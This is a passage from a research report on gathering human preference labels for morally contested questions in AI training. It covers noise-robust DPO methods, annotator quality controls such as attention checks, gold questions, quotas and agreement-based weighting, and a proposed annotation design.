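| Dr. DPO, favouring short replies | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 59.8 |
| GAPO, favouring short replies | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 52.0 |

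Reversing 20% of the labels at random lowered ordinary DPO's score by less than half a point, while reversing 20% in favour of short replies lowered it by nine points. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the type of noise makes little difference. The individual figures are rough, since DPO did worse when 10% of the labels were reversed in favour of short replies than when 20% were.

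Dr. DPO did worse than chance once a fifth of the labels favoured short replies. A plausible explanation is that such methods give less weight to labels that contradict what the model has already learned, so if the model has learned the bias, they discount the correct labels.

### What noise-robust training can repair

According to *PORT* (2026), most methods of this kind soften every label, filter out suspicious comparisons or give them less weight. *PLC-DPO* (2026) instead estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives a label full weight if the model agrees with it or only mildly disagrees. The weight falls as the disagreement grows, and the label can end up reversed.

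These methods work well against random flips. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons and measured how often its replies beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. With 30% of labels flipped, its replies won 34.5% of the time when it was trained by ordinary DPO, 40.0% with Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, 54.0% with *PLC-DPO* and 55.1% with the new method.

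Biased flips are much harder to repair. In simulations, Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between the learned and true preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. The error was 0.153 with correct labels, 0.591 with ordinary training on the flipped labels, and 0.566 with the new method, which was the best of the seven they tested. The new method removed only about 6% of the error that the flips added. Their test on a language model did not include biased flips.

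*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses the problem by letting the chance of a flip depend on the length of the replies and on how clearly the model prefers one of them. This could correct for annotators who tire of long replies, but it would correct for annotators who misjudge questions about religion only if the developer already suspected this and added religion as a feature.

A single label contains very little evidence about whether it is wrong, and on a contested moral question, a mistaken label looks the same as a sincere minority opinion. Luo and colleagues calculated the lowest error rate any software could achieve in identifying flipped labels, even if it knew the true reward gap and considered correct and flipped labels equally likely beforehand. That rate is 1% when people split 99 to 1, 20% when they split 80 to 20, and 40% when they split 60 to 40.

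Many of the corrections also fall on sound labels. In Luo and colleagues' language-model test, only 26% to 51% of the total correction fell on labels the researchers had flipped. Cho and colleagues report that, with 20% of labels flipped, about 70% of the labels in GAPO's lowest-weighted fifth of comparisons were unflipped. If the unflipped labels include sincere dissent, these methods can make a divided question look settled, the opposite of what random flips do.

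### Real disagreement in place of simulated flips

In all these training experiments, the researchers flipped the labels themselves. Other studies start with the labels people actually gave, so researchers have to work out which are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software that flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data as suspicious. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels in the same data that conflicted with a trained model's output. A model trained by DPO on the altered labels beat its starting version 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels.

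This suggests that many of the disputed labels were unhelpful for training, but not that they were mistakes. Yeh and colleagues audited the same dataset and traced most low agreement to differences of opinion. Reversing such labels makes the data more consistent by replacing one side's opinion with the other's.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses a more realistic kind of noise. It pairs about 155,000 human comparisons with an AI judge's labels, which match the human labels 68% of the time. These disagreements are real and probably cluster in certain kinds of content, but they are not annotators' errors, and the comparisons are not specifically about moral questions.

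Ali and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the question of those described here, because they trained models on real people's conflicting ratings. But they could not tell which ratings the raters would have taken back.

To measure how much of the annotators' own error reaches a model, researchers could ask the same annotators to judge a set of moral comparisons twice, the second time after reading a colleague's reasons for the opposite choice. They could then train one model on the first answers and another on the second. If the two models behaved alike, most of that error would have averaged out. If they differed mainly on a few topics, the errors on those topics would have leaned in one direction, and collecting more first answers would not have helped.

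## Which quality controls work for moral labelling

A quality control suits moral labelling if a careful person can pass it whatever their moral views. An attention check that tells annotators to select "Satisfied" meets this standard. Requiring annotators to agree with the others does not, because it counts against anyone with unusual views. The table applies this standard to the common controls, assuming that the developer wants to know what a community thinks. If annotators are only applying a company's written policy, the developer can use most of these controls unchanged.

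| Control | What it detects | Sincere dissent lost | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-rating threshold | Workers with many rejected tasks | Little | No, since nearly everyone passes |
| Elite worker status | Workers the platform trusts | The views of newer workers | With changes, for part of the pool |
| Limits on prior exposure | Familiarity with the questions | The views of experienced workers | With changes, as a cap on each person's labels |
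| Quotas and weighting | Missing groups | None, and they restore some | With changes, if people state who they are beforehand |
| Identity and AI-use checks | False accounts, chatbot answers | Little, apart from false alarms | Yes, with human review |
| Attention and comprehension checks | People who do not read | Almost none | Yes |
| Gold questions | Departures from a fixed answer | A lot on contested items | With changes, for facts and clear policy only |
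| Repeated and reworded items | Unstable answers | A lot if used to remove people | With changes, to measure noise |
| "Equal" or "unsure" option | Forced choices | None, and it recovers some | Yes |
| Agreement-based weighting | Departures from the majority | A lot | No |

### Approval ratings, elite status and experience

Almost every worker has a high approval rating, so the rating does little to identify careless ones. Robinson and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to recruit MTurk workers with ratings below 90%, which drew only 30 people in ten days. In Shimoni and Axelrod's 2024 tests, a 95% threshold made no detectable difference. In moral tasks, requesters may also reject labels they disagree with, in which case a worker's rating partly reflects how often the worker agreed with past requesters.

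The evidence on Amazon's elite "Masters" status looks contradictory. Shimoni and Axelrod found Masters far more careful than other workers, but Trenge and Griffith (2024), in *Master Turkers*, found the reverse. They gave about 300 MTurk workers two ten-item questionnaires and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related items (1 is perfect consistency). Alpha was 0.34 for Masters and 0.76 for other workers on a self-esteem scale, and 0.73 and 0.82 on a scale of positive feelings.

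The two studies identified Masters differently. Shimoni and Axelrod used Amazon's own qualification, while Trenge and Griffith asked workers whether they had it. Half said they did, and nearly half of those had been on MTurk for a year or less. Someone who says yes to everything would claim to be a Master, and would also agree both that they are satisfied with themselves and that they are not. Half the self-esteem items are reversed, so agreeing with everything would make answers inconsistent on that scale but not on the other, which has no reversed items. The results fit this pattern, so the low consistency figure probably comes from workers who falsely claimed to be Masters.

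Genuine Masters may well be careful, but Amazon does not publish how its algorithm chooses them. A developer who hires from any vendor's top tier has the same problem, because workers could have reached it through care, speed or a willingness to please. Such workers are a sensible choice for applying a written policy, but they should make up only part of the pool when the goal is to measure public opinion.

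Workers may also know the questions too well, which limits on prior exposure can address. Robinson and colleagues recommend that researchers sometimes exclude highly experienced workers or fill fixed shares of a sample from each level of experience. Excluding experienced workers is poorly suited to moral labelling, because annotators gain experience from the labelling itself. Reserving places for newcomers and capping the number of labels per person are both practical. A cap also prevents a few people from dominating a dataset, as 20 did in Anthropic's 2022 data.

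### Quotas and people who misstate who they are

Quotas and weighting depend on people telling the truth about themselves, but quotas give them a reason to lie. Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) report in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* that they became suspicious when 17% of participants in a study for smokers over 50 had the same worker accounts as participants in a study for athletes under 35.

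To measure the problem, they surveyed 1,108 American MTurk workers about their characteristics when nothing depended on the answers. Later they offered the same workers paid studies that only certain people could take, and counted how many changed their earlier answers to qualify. For most of the studies, they also asked a comparison group the same question when payment didn't depend on the answer.

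| Requirement | Met it in the first survey | Paid participants who had changed their answer to qualify | Changed it when nothing depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | Not measured |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |

Rare groups tend to attract the most impostors, because more people fall outside the group and would have to lie to take part. These are also the groups a developer is most likely to recruit separately.

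The impostors also gave different answers. Participants in the Catholic study rated their agreement with Pope Francis's remark that a person who thinks only of building walls is not Christian. People raised Catholic averaged 3.9 out of 5 and impostors 3.4. With 39% impostors, a researcher who trusted the screening question would have estimated average Catholic agreement at 3.7. In the study for women, men posing as women liked pink phone covers more than the real women did, though other men strongly disliked them. An annotator who pretends to be Muslim to fill a quota might likewise answer according to a stereotype of Muslim morality. Weighting would magnify the error, because a developer who triples the weight of a small group's answers would also triple the weight of the impostors' answers.

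Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend asking about people's characteristics in an earlier survey and inviting only those who qualify. Labelling projects can use this method unchanged. Panels that store members' profiles already do something similar, though members may learn which profiles bring in more work. Truthful profiles still don't guarantee representative opinions, as Chandler and colleagues' screened panel showed.

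### Checks for identity, AI use and attention

Asking for proof keeps impostors out but may drive away honest people too. Netzer advertised a study for people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 workers started it, and all but 33 left when the survey asked for a screenshot. Some of those who left were surely impostors, but others may not have wanted to reveal their accounts. Pew had the same problem when it asked people for their names and addresses. A panel that verifies identity once, when people join, doesn't need to ask for documents in every task.

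Checks for AI use also carry over to moral labelling, but failing one doesn't prove that someone used AI. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of panels, 2.4% of people who took the survey in person failed at least one test, compared with 6.0% on Prolific. If honest Prolific members fail by accident as often as people tested in person, about two in five of those flagged did nothing wrong. A person should review each flagged case before the developer deletes any data. Clear rules about AI use also help. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes a dataset whose annotators were allowed to use a search engine but not a language model.

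Attention checks remove almost no dissent as long as they contain nothing moral, and the two early checks that Stagnaro and colleagues tested did not make samples less representative. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025), participants labelled whether questions to a chatbot called for an opinion or a value judgment. A single control question, which tested whether they had understood this task, removed 6 of 86 people.

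Attention checks become less effective when they are reused. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues quote a worker who, after noticing that one requester kept the same checks for days, set up software to click through them. AI systems also pass most standard checks. A comprehension question about the replies on the screen, such as which one mentions legal penalties, is harder to prepare for. It also tests whether the annotator read the replies. It would not stop a capable AI agent, and it may exclude people with limited English, so a developer who wants their views should offer the task in other languages.

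### When a gold question is legitimate

Coyne accepts gold questions when annotators extend the designers' judgment or supply evidence about a fact, but not when annotators represent a community's views or have authority to decide. Coyne calls it self-defeating for a developer to ask for community standards and then remove people who disagree with the designers.

In the example of the manager who does not want to hire women, a legitimate gold question could be factual, such as whether Reply B describes the penalties for discrimination, or about policy, such as whether Reply A complies with a written rule against helping users break employment law. Which reply is more ethical cannot be a gold question if the aim is to learn what people think. The instructions should make clear which kind of question the annotator is answering. In Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?" calls for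 the designers' view, while asking whether most people would find something offensive calls for the community's.

Kraus and Kroll make a similar distinction between types of task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, classifying a picture leaves some room for doubt, and identifying sexist language requires annotators to use their own beliefs. Forcing annotators to agree on the last type of task can produce labels that are consistent but meaningless. Kraus and Kroll cite a project whose coders followed strict definitions of television violence, agreed closely, and put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

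Gold questions seem to identify people whose other labels are more accurate. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gave 90 annotators nine comparisons each, two of them gold, and paid a bonus for getting both right. Annotators who did so were also more accurate on the other seven. Gold questions that looked like ordinary comparisons separated the two groups better than ones that told annotators what to answer. Accuracy here means matching labels already in the dataset, so on moral questions, people could do well on both the gold questions and the other comparisons because they share the outlook of whoever wrote those labels.

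Researchers still use gold items on contested topics. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arabic speakers judged Facebook posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict. The researchers mixed in 50 control posts they had written themselves and rejected anyone who got less than 80% right. The 106 people who passed averaged 94%. This check is sound if people on every side would give the same answers to the control posts, but otherwise it filters participants by their politics.

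The quality check for the values dataset in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* has a different flaw, because annotators could pass it by calling every item inappropriate. Ten of every 50 items were anchors that a preliminary judgment had marked as very likely inappropriate, and the work passed if annotators confirmed more than 95% of them. The project also discarded items whose labels could not be reconciled, which removed the clearest moral disagreements from the dataset.

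Even near-unanimous moral questions can screen out many careful, honest people when used as gold questions. Suppose 95% of such people give the expected answer to each of five questions, and a developer requires all five. If dissent on one question is unrelated to dissent on the others, 23% of them will fail.

### Repeated and reworded items

Showing annotators the same item twice tests whether they answer consistently, so it needs no correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) found that this often detects careless annotators better than comparing them with an expert, especially when preferences are split nearly evenly. On an evenly split question, an expert's label will contradict a careful annotator's about half the time, so disagreement with the expert isn't evidence of carelessness.

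The method works less well on moral questions because careful people also contradict themselves. In the hardest kidney cases, participants departed from their usual answer about 20% of the time. At that rate, one person's two answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who clicks at random.

Six repeated items cannot reliably separate careful people from random clickers, and comprehension questions do it better. A rule that removes anyone with four or more contradictions would catch only 34% of random clickers and would wrongly remove 9% of careful people. If the cases were as easy as the easiest kidney ones, the rule would remove only 0.2% of careful people but would still miss two-thirds of random clickers.

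Repeats are more useful for measuring noise across the group. If 20% of repeated pairs contradict each other, and errors are independent and equally likely each time, about 11% of single answers are the opposite of the person's usual judgment. Noise-robust training requires this flip rate, which developers otherwise have to guess. Reworded items show how much the result depends on phrasing. When a new wording shifts most people's ratings in one direction, as with the reactor requests in PluriHarms, developers should suspect a problem with the item rather than with the raters.

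### An option for no preference

Bigman and Gray showed how much leaving out an "equal" option can distort moral answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, offered a similar option on ordinary preference data. Thirty-three computer science students labelled 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, half from the helpfulness task and half from the harmlessness task, with two students per item. They labelled the items in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each reply alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared two replies and could choose neither.

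The students reported no preference in 20% of comparisons. Without that option, they would have had to pick a side, and nobody could have distinguished those forced choices from real preferences.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, although developers usually collect comparisons because they expect them to be. Agreement between students, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons.

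They then turned each student's ratings into preferences and compared them with the same student's direct comparisons. The two matched 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% match between two different students who both made comparisons. Changing the format therefore altered the labels about as often as changing the student did, but it reversed the preference less often. The same student picked opposite replies in 12% of cases, compared with 19% for two different students. In the remaining mismatches, one of the two answers was "no preference". People seem fairly consistent about which reply is better, but much less so about whether the difference is worth reporting.

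Few items caused strong disagreement in both formats, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. That conclusion is too strong. With only two students per item, whether a pair disagrees is partly luck, so few items would cause strong disagreement in both formats even if some were always more divisive.

They also compared student annotators with language models of at most 8 billion parameters. The models mostly agreed closely with one another but only moderately with the students, and the items that divided the models were almost never the ones that divided the students. A developer who replaced people with models of this kind would therefore not learn which moral questions people disagree on.

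A lazy annotator can choose an extra option such as "no preference" every time. The answer is also ambiguous, because it could mean that both replies are good, that both are bad, or that the annotator does not understand them. Separate options would distinguish these meanings. Averaging the answers can also hide disagreement. Kraus and Kroll scored "yes", "maybe" and "no" as 1, 2 and 3 and averaged the scores, so a question on which everyone says "maybe" gets the same score as one that splits people evenly between "yes" and "no". Keeping the share of annotators who chose each answer avoids this.

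### How agreement-based weighting works

Some developers let software decide which annotators to trust by comparing their labels. The standard method dates from 1979, when, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. It works like this:

1. Give each item a provisional label, such as the majority's choice.
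2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates, one for each possible true label.
3. Use the error rates to calculate a new probability for each item's label, so that more accurate annotators count for more.
4. Recalculate the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators make different kinds of errors, because a majority vote treats all annotators alike. The version for yes-or-no labels in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts from random guesses about each annotator's accuracy, but starting from a majority vote is easier to follow by hand.

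Suppose ten annotators label 100 requests as harmful or acceptable. They all consider 40 harmful and 40 acceptable. The other 20 ask for information about recreational drugs. Seven annotators think answering these is harmful, and three think it is acceptable because adults are entitled to the information. All ten are equally careful. Each mistakenly contradicts their own view on 5% of the requests in each of these three groups, and no two make a mistake on the same request.

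The majority vote labels 60 requests harmful, including all 20 about drugs, and 40 acceptable. Measured against those labels, the annotators look like this:

| | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted their own view | 5% | 5% |
| Called a "harmful" request acceptable | 3 of 60 (5%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Called an "acceptable" request harmful | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

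The method now reconsiders a drug request that seven people called harmful and three called acceptable. It multiplies the share of requests with each label by the probability of these ten votes if that label is true:

Harmful: 0.6 × 0.95⁷ × 0.35³ ≈ 0.018

Acceptable: 0.4 × 0.05⁷ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0000000003

The odds that the request is "really" harmful come to about 67 million to one, even though the labellers split seven to three. The labels stay the same in the next round, so the error rates do too, and the method stops. It estimates that the three dissenters miss about a third of harmful requests, though they were as careful as everyone else. If the developer removes everyone with an error rate above 20%, the share of "harmful" labels on the drug requests rises from 68% to 95%.

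Keeping the dissenters doesn't solve the problem, because the method gives a dissenter's "acceptable" vote about a third of the weight of a majority member's. Suppose the three dissenters and three of the seven majority members call a new request acceptable, and the other four call it harmful. The method puts the probability of "harmful" at 59%, even though six of the ten called the request acceptable.

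The method makes this mistake because it assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. If the three dissenters erred independently at a rate of 35%, all three would make the same error on two or three of the 60 "harmful" requests. In the example, they do so on 17. A developer can check for shared errors like these, and finding them is a good reason not to use the method.

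### Tests of agreement-based filters

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% with one set of views and 20% with another. As the share of items the two groups disagreed on grew, Dawid and Skene's method and similar ones still recovered the majority's labels but increasingly missed the minority's. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a method that gives each item a single label must be wrong for one group whenever the groups disagree.

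Their alternative estimates a separate label for each group, so dissent shared within a group no longer counts as error. In the simulation, its estimates of each annotator's carefulness correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used relative of Dawid and Skene's method. On real data, it improved predictions of groups' judgments of politeness, but not of offensiveness.

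The method requires the developer to know which groups matter. The three dissenters in the example might have nothing in common except their opinion about drugs, and demographics usually explain little of the variation in individual judgments. The method also needs many labels per item to cover small groups. With five annotators per item, a group that makes up 10% of the pool will have no members judging 59% of the items.

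The best evidence from real labels comes from *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025). They needed datasets that still included the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. One contains safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, 19 of whom its creators had identified as spammers. The other is a survey of 207 MTurk workers, including 40 spammers, about their working conditions. Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator with MACE, average pairwise agreement, and CrowdTruth, which accounts for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest scorers, a few at a time.

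On the safety ratings, MACE and pairwise agreement identified spammers slightly better than a baseline that removed nobody, as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. On the survey, no method beat that baseline. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the sincere annotators.

The filters work well against people who click at random, but they failed here because most real spammers in these datasets answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. If that answer is also the most popular one, the spammer agrees with others quite often, and more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. This evidence comes from only two datasets, whose creators may have mislabelled some people as spammers. But the result matches the worked example, and a developer has little to gain from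 using these filters on moral labels.

Convention keeps agreement-based quality controls in use. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) draws on interviews with people who build datasets, one of whom said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. Yet the paper notes that reviewers may still ask for agreement figures and judge a dataset poor if the figures are low.

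### A design for one batch of comparisons

Suppose a developer wants to know how adults in one country judge pairs of replies to 300 morally difficult requests. In the design below, 200 annotators each see 40 screens: 30 new comparisons, four exact repeats, two reworded comparisons and four comprehension questions. Each of the 300 comparisons gets 20 independent judgments.

| Part of the design | Choice | Basis |
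|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Quotas filled from profiles that people completed earlier | Sharpe Wessling and colleagues |
| Quota variables | Age, sex, education, religion and party | Judgment, guided by the gaps Chandler and colleagues found |
| Experience | A quarter of places for people new to labelling | Robinson and colleagues for reserving places, judgment for the share |
| Judgments per comparison | 20 | Ivey and colleagues, whose method needed more than 15 to recover the views of a 10% minority well |
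| Question | Which reply the annotator personally finds morally better | Coyne for fixing the standard, judgment for the wording |
| Answers | Reply A, Reply B, both good, both bad, cannot judge | Bigman and Gray, and Dsouza and Kovatchev, for offering a way out, judgment for the three versions |
| Repeated items | 10% exact repeats with the replies swapped, 5% reworded | The kidney studies for repeating items, judgment for the shares |
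| Attention checks | Two at the start | Stagnaro and colleagues |
| Comprehension checks | Four factual questions about replies on the screen | Judgment |
| AI use | A request not to use chatbots, a record of pasting, and human review of suspicious cases | Veselovsky and colleagues for the request, Zhang and colleagues' false alarms for the review |
| Moral gold questions and agreement-based weighting | None | Coyne, and Fleisig and colleagues |

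The software randomizes the order of the screens and the side on which each reply appears, separately for each annotator. The developer stores every answer with an anonymous identifier and trains on the share of annotators who chose each reply rather than on the majority verdict.

The developer removes an annotator's work only if the annotator fails at least two of the six checks, chooses the reply on the same side in at least 33 of the 36 comparisons, or turns out on review to have used a chatbot. These thresholds are judgment calls. If each check has four possible answers, someone who clicks at random will fail at least two of them 99.5% of the time, while a careful person who slips on 5% of checks will do so about 3% of the time. The same-side rule is meant to catch the fixed answers that Fleisig and colleagues found among identifiable spammers. Because the sides are shuffled, no moral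 view would lead anyone to choose one side that often, and someone clicking at random would do so less than once in a million times.

The checks catch only about 22% of people who guess on one screen in five and read the rest, so most of them stay in. The developer can use the repeats to correct the training for their guesses. Four repeats are too few to judge one person, so contradictions never count against an individual, but the 800 repeats across the group are enough to estimate the rate of contradiction to within one or two percentage points.

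Ten of the 40 screens are repeats or checks, so a quarter of the paid time produces no new comparisons. A developer with less money should reduce the number of requests before cutting the repeats and checks.

Before deleting labels from people who failed the checks, the developer should compare their choices with everyone else's. If the order of the two replies is shuffled, careless clicks should divide about evenly between them. If the people who failed prefer one kind of reply as strongly as everyone else does, many of them probably read the replies, and the developer should keep their labels and rewrite the checks.
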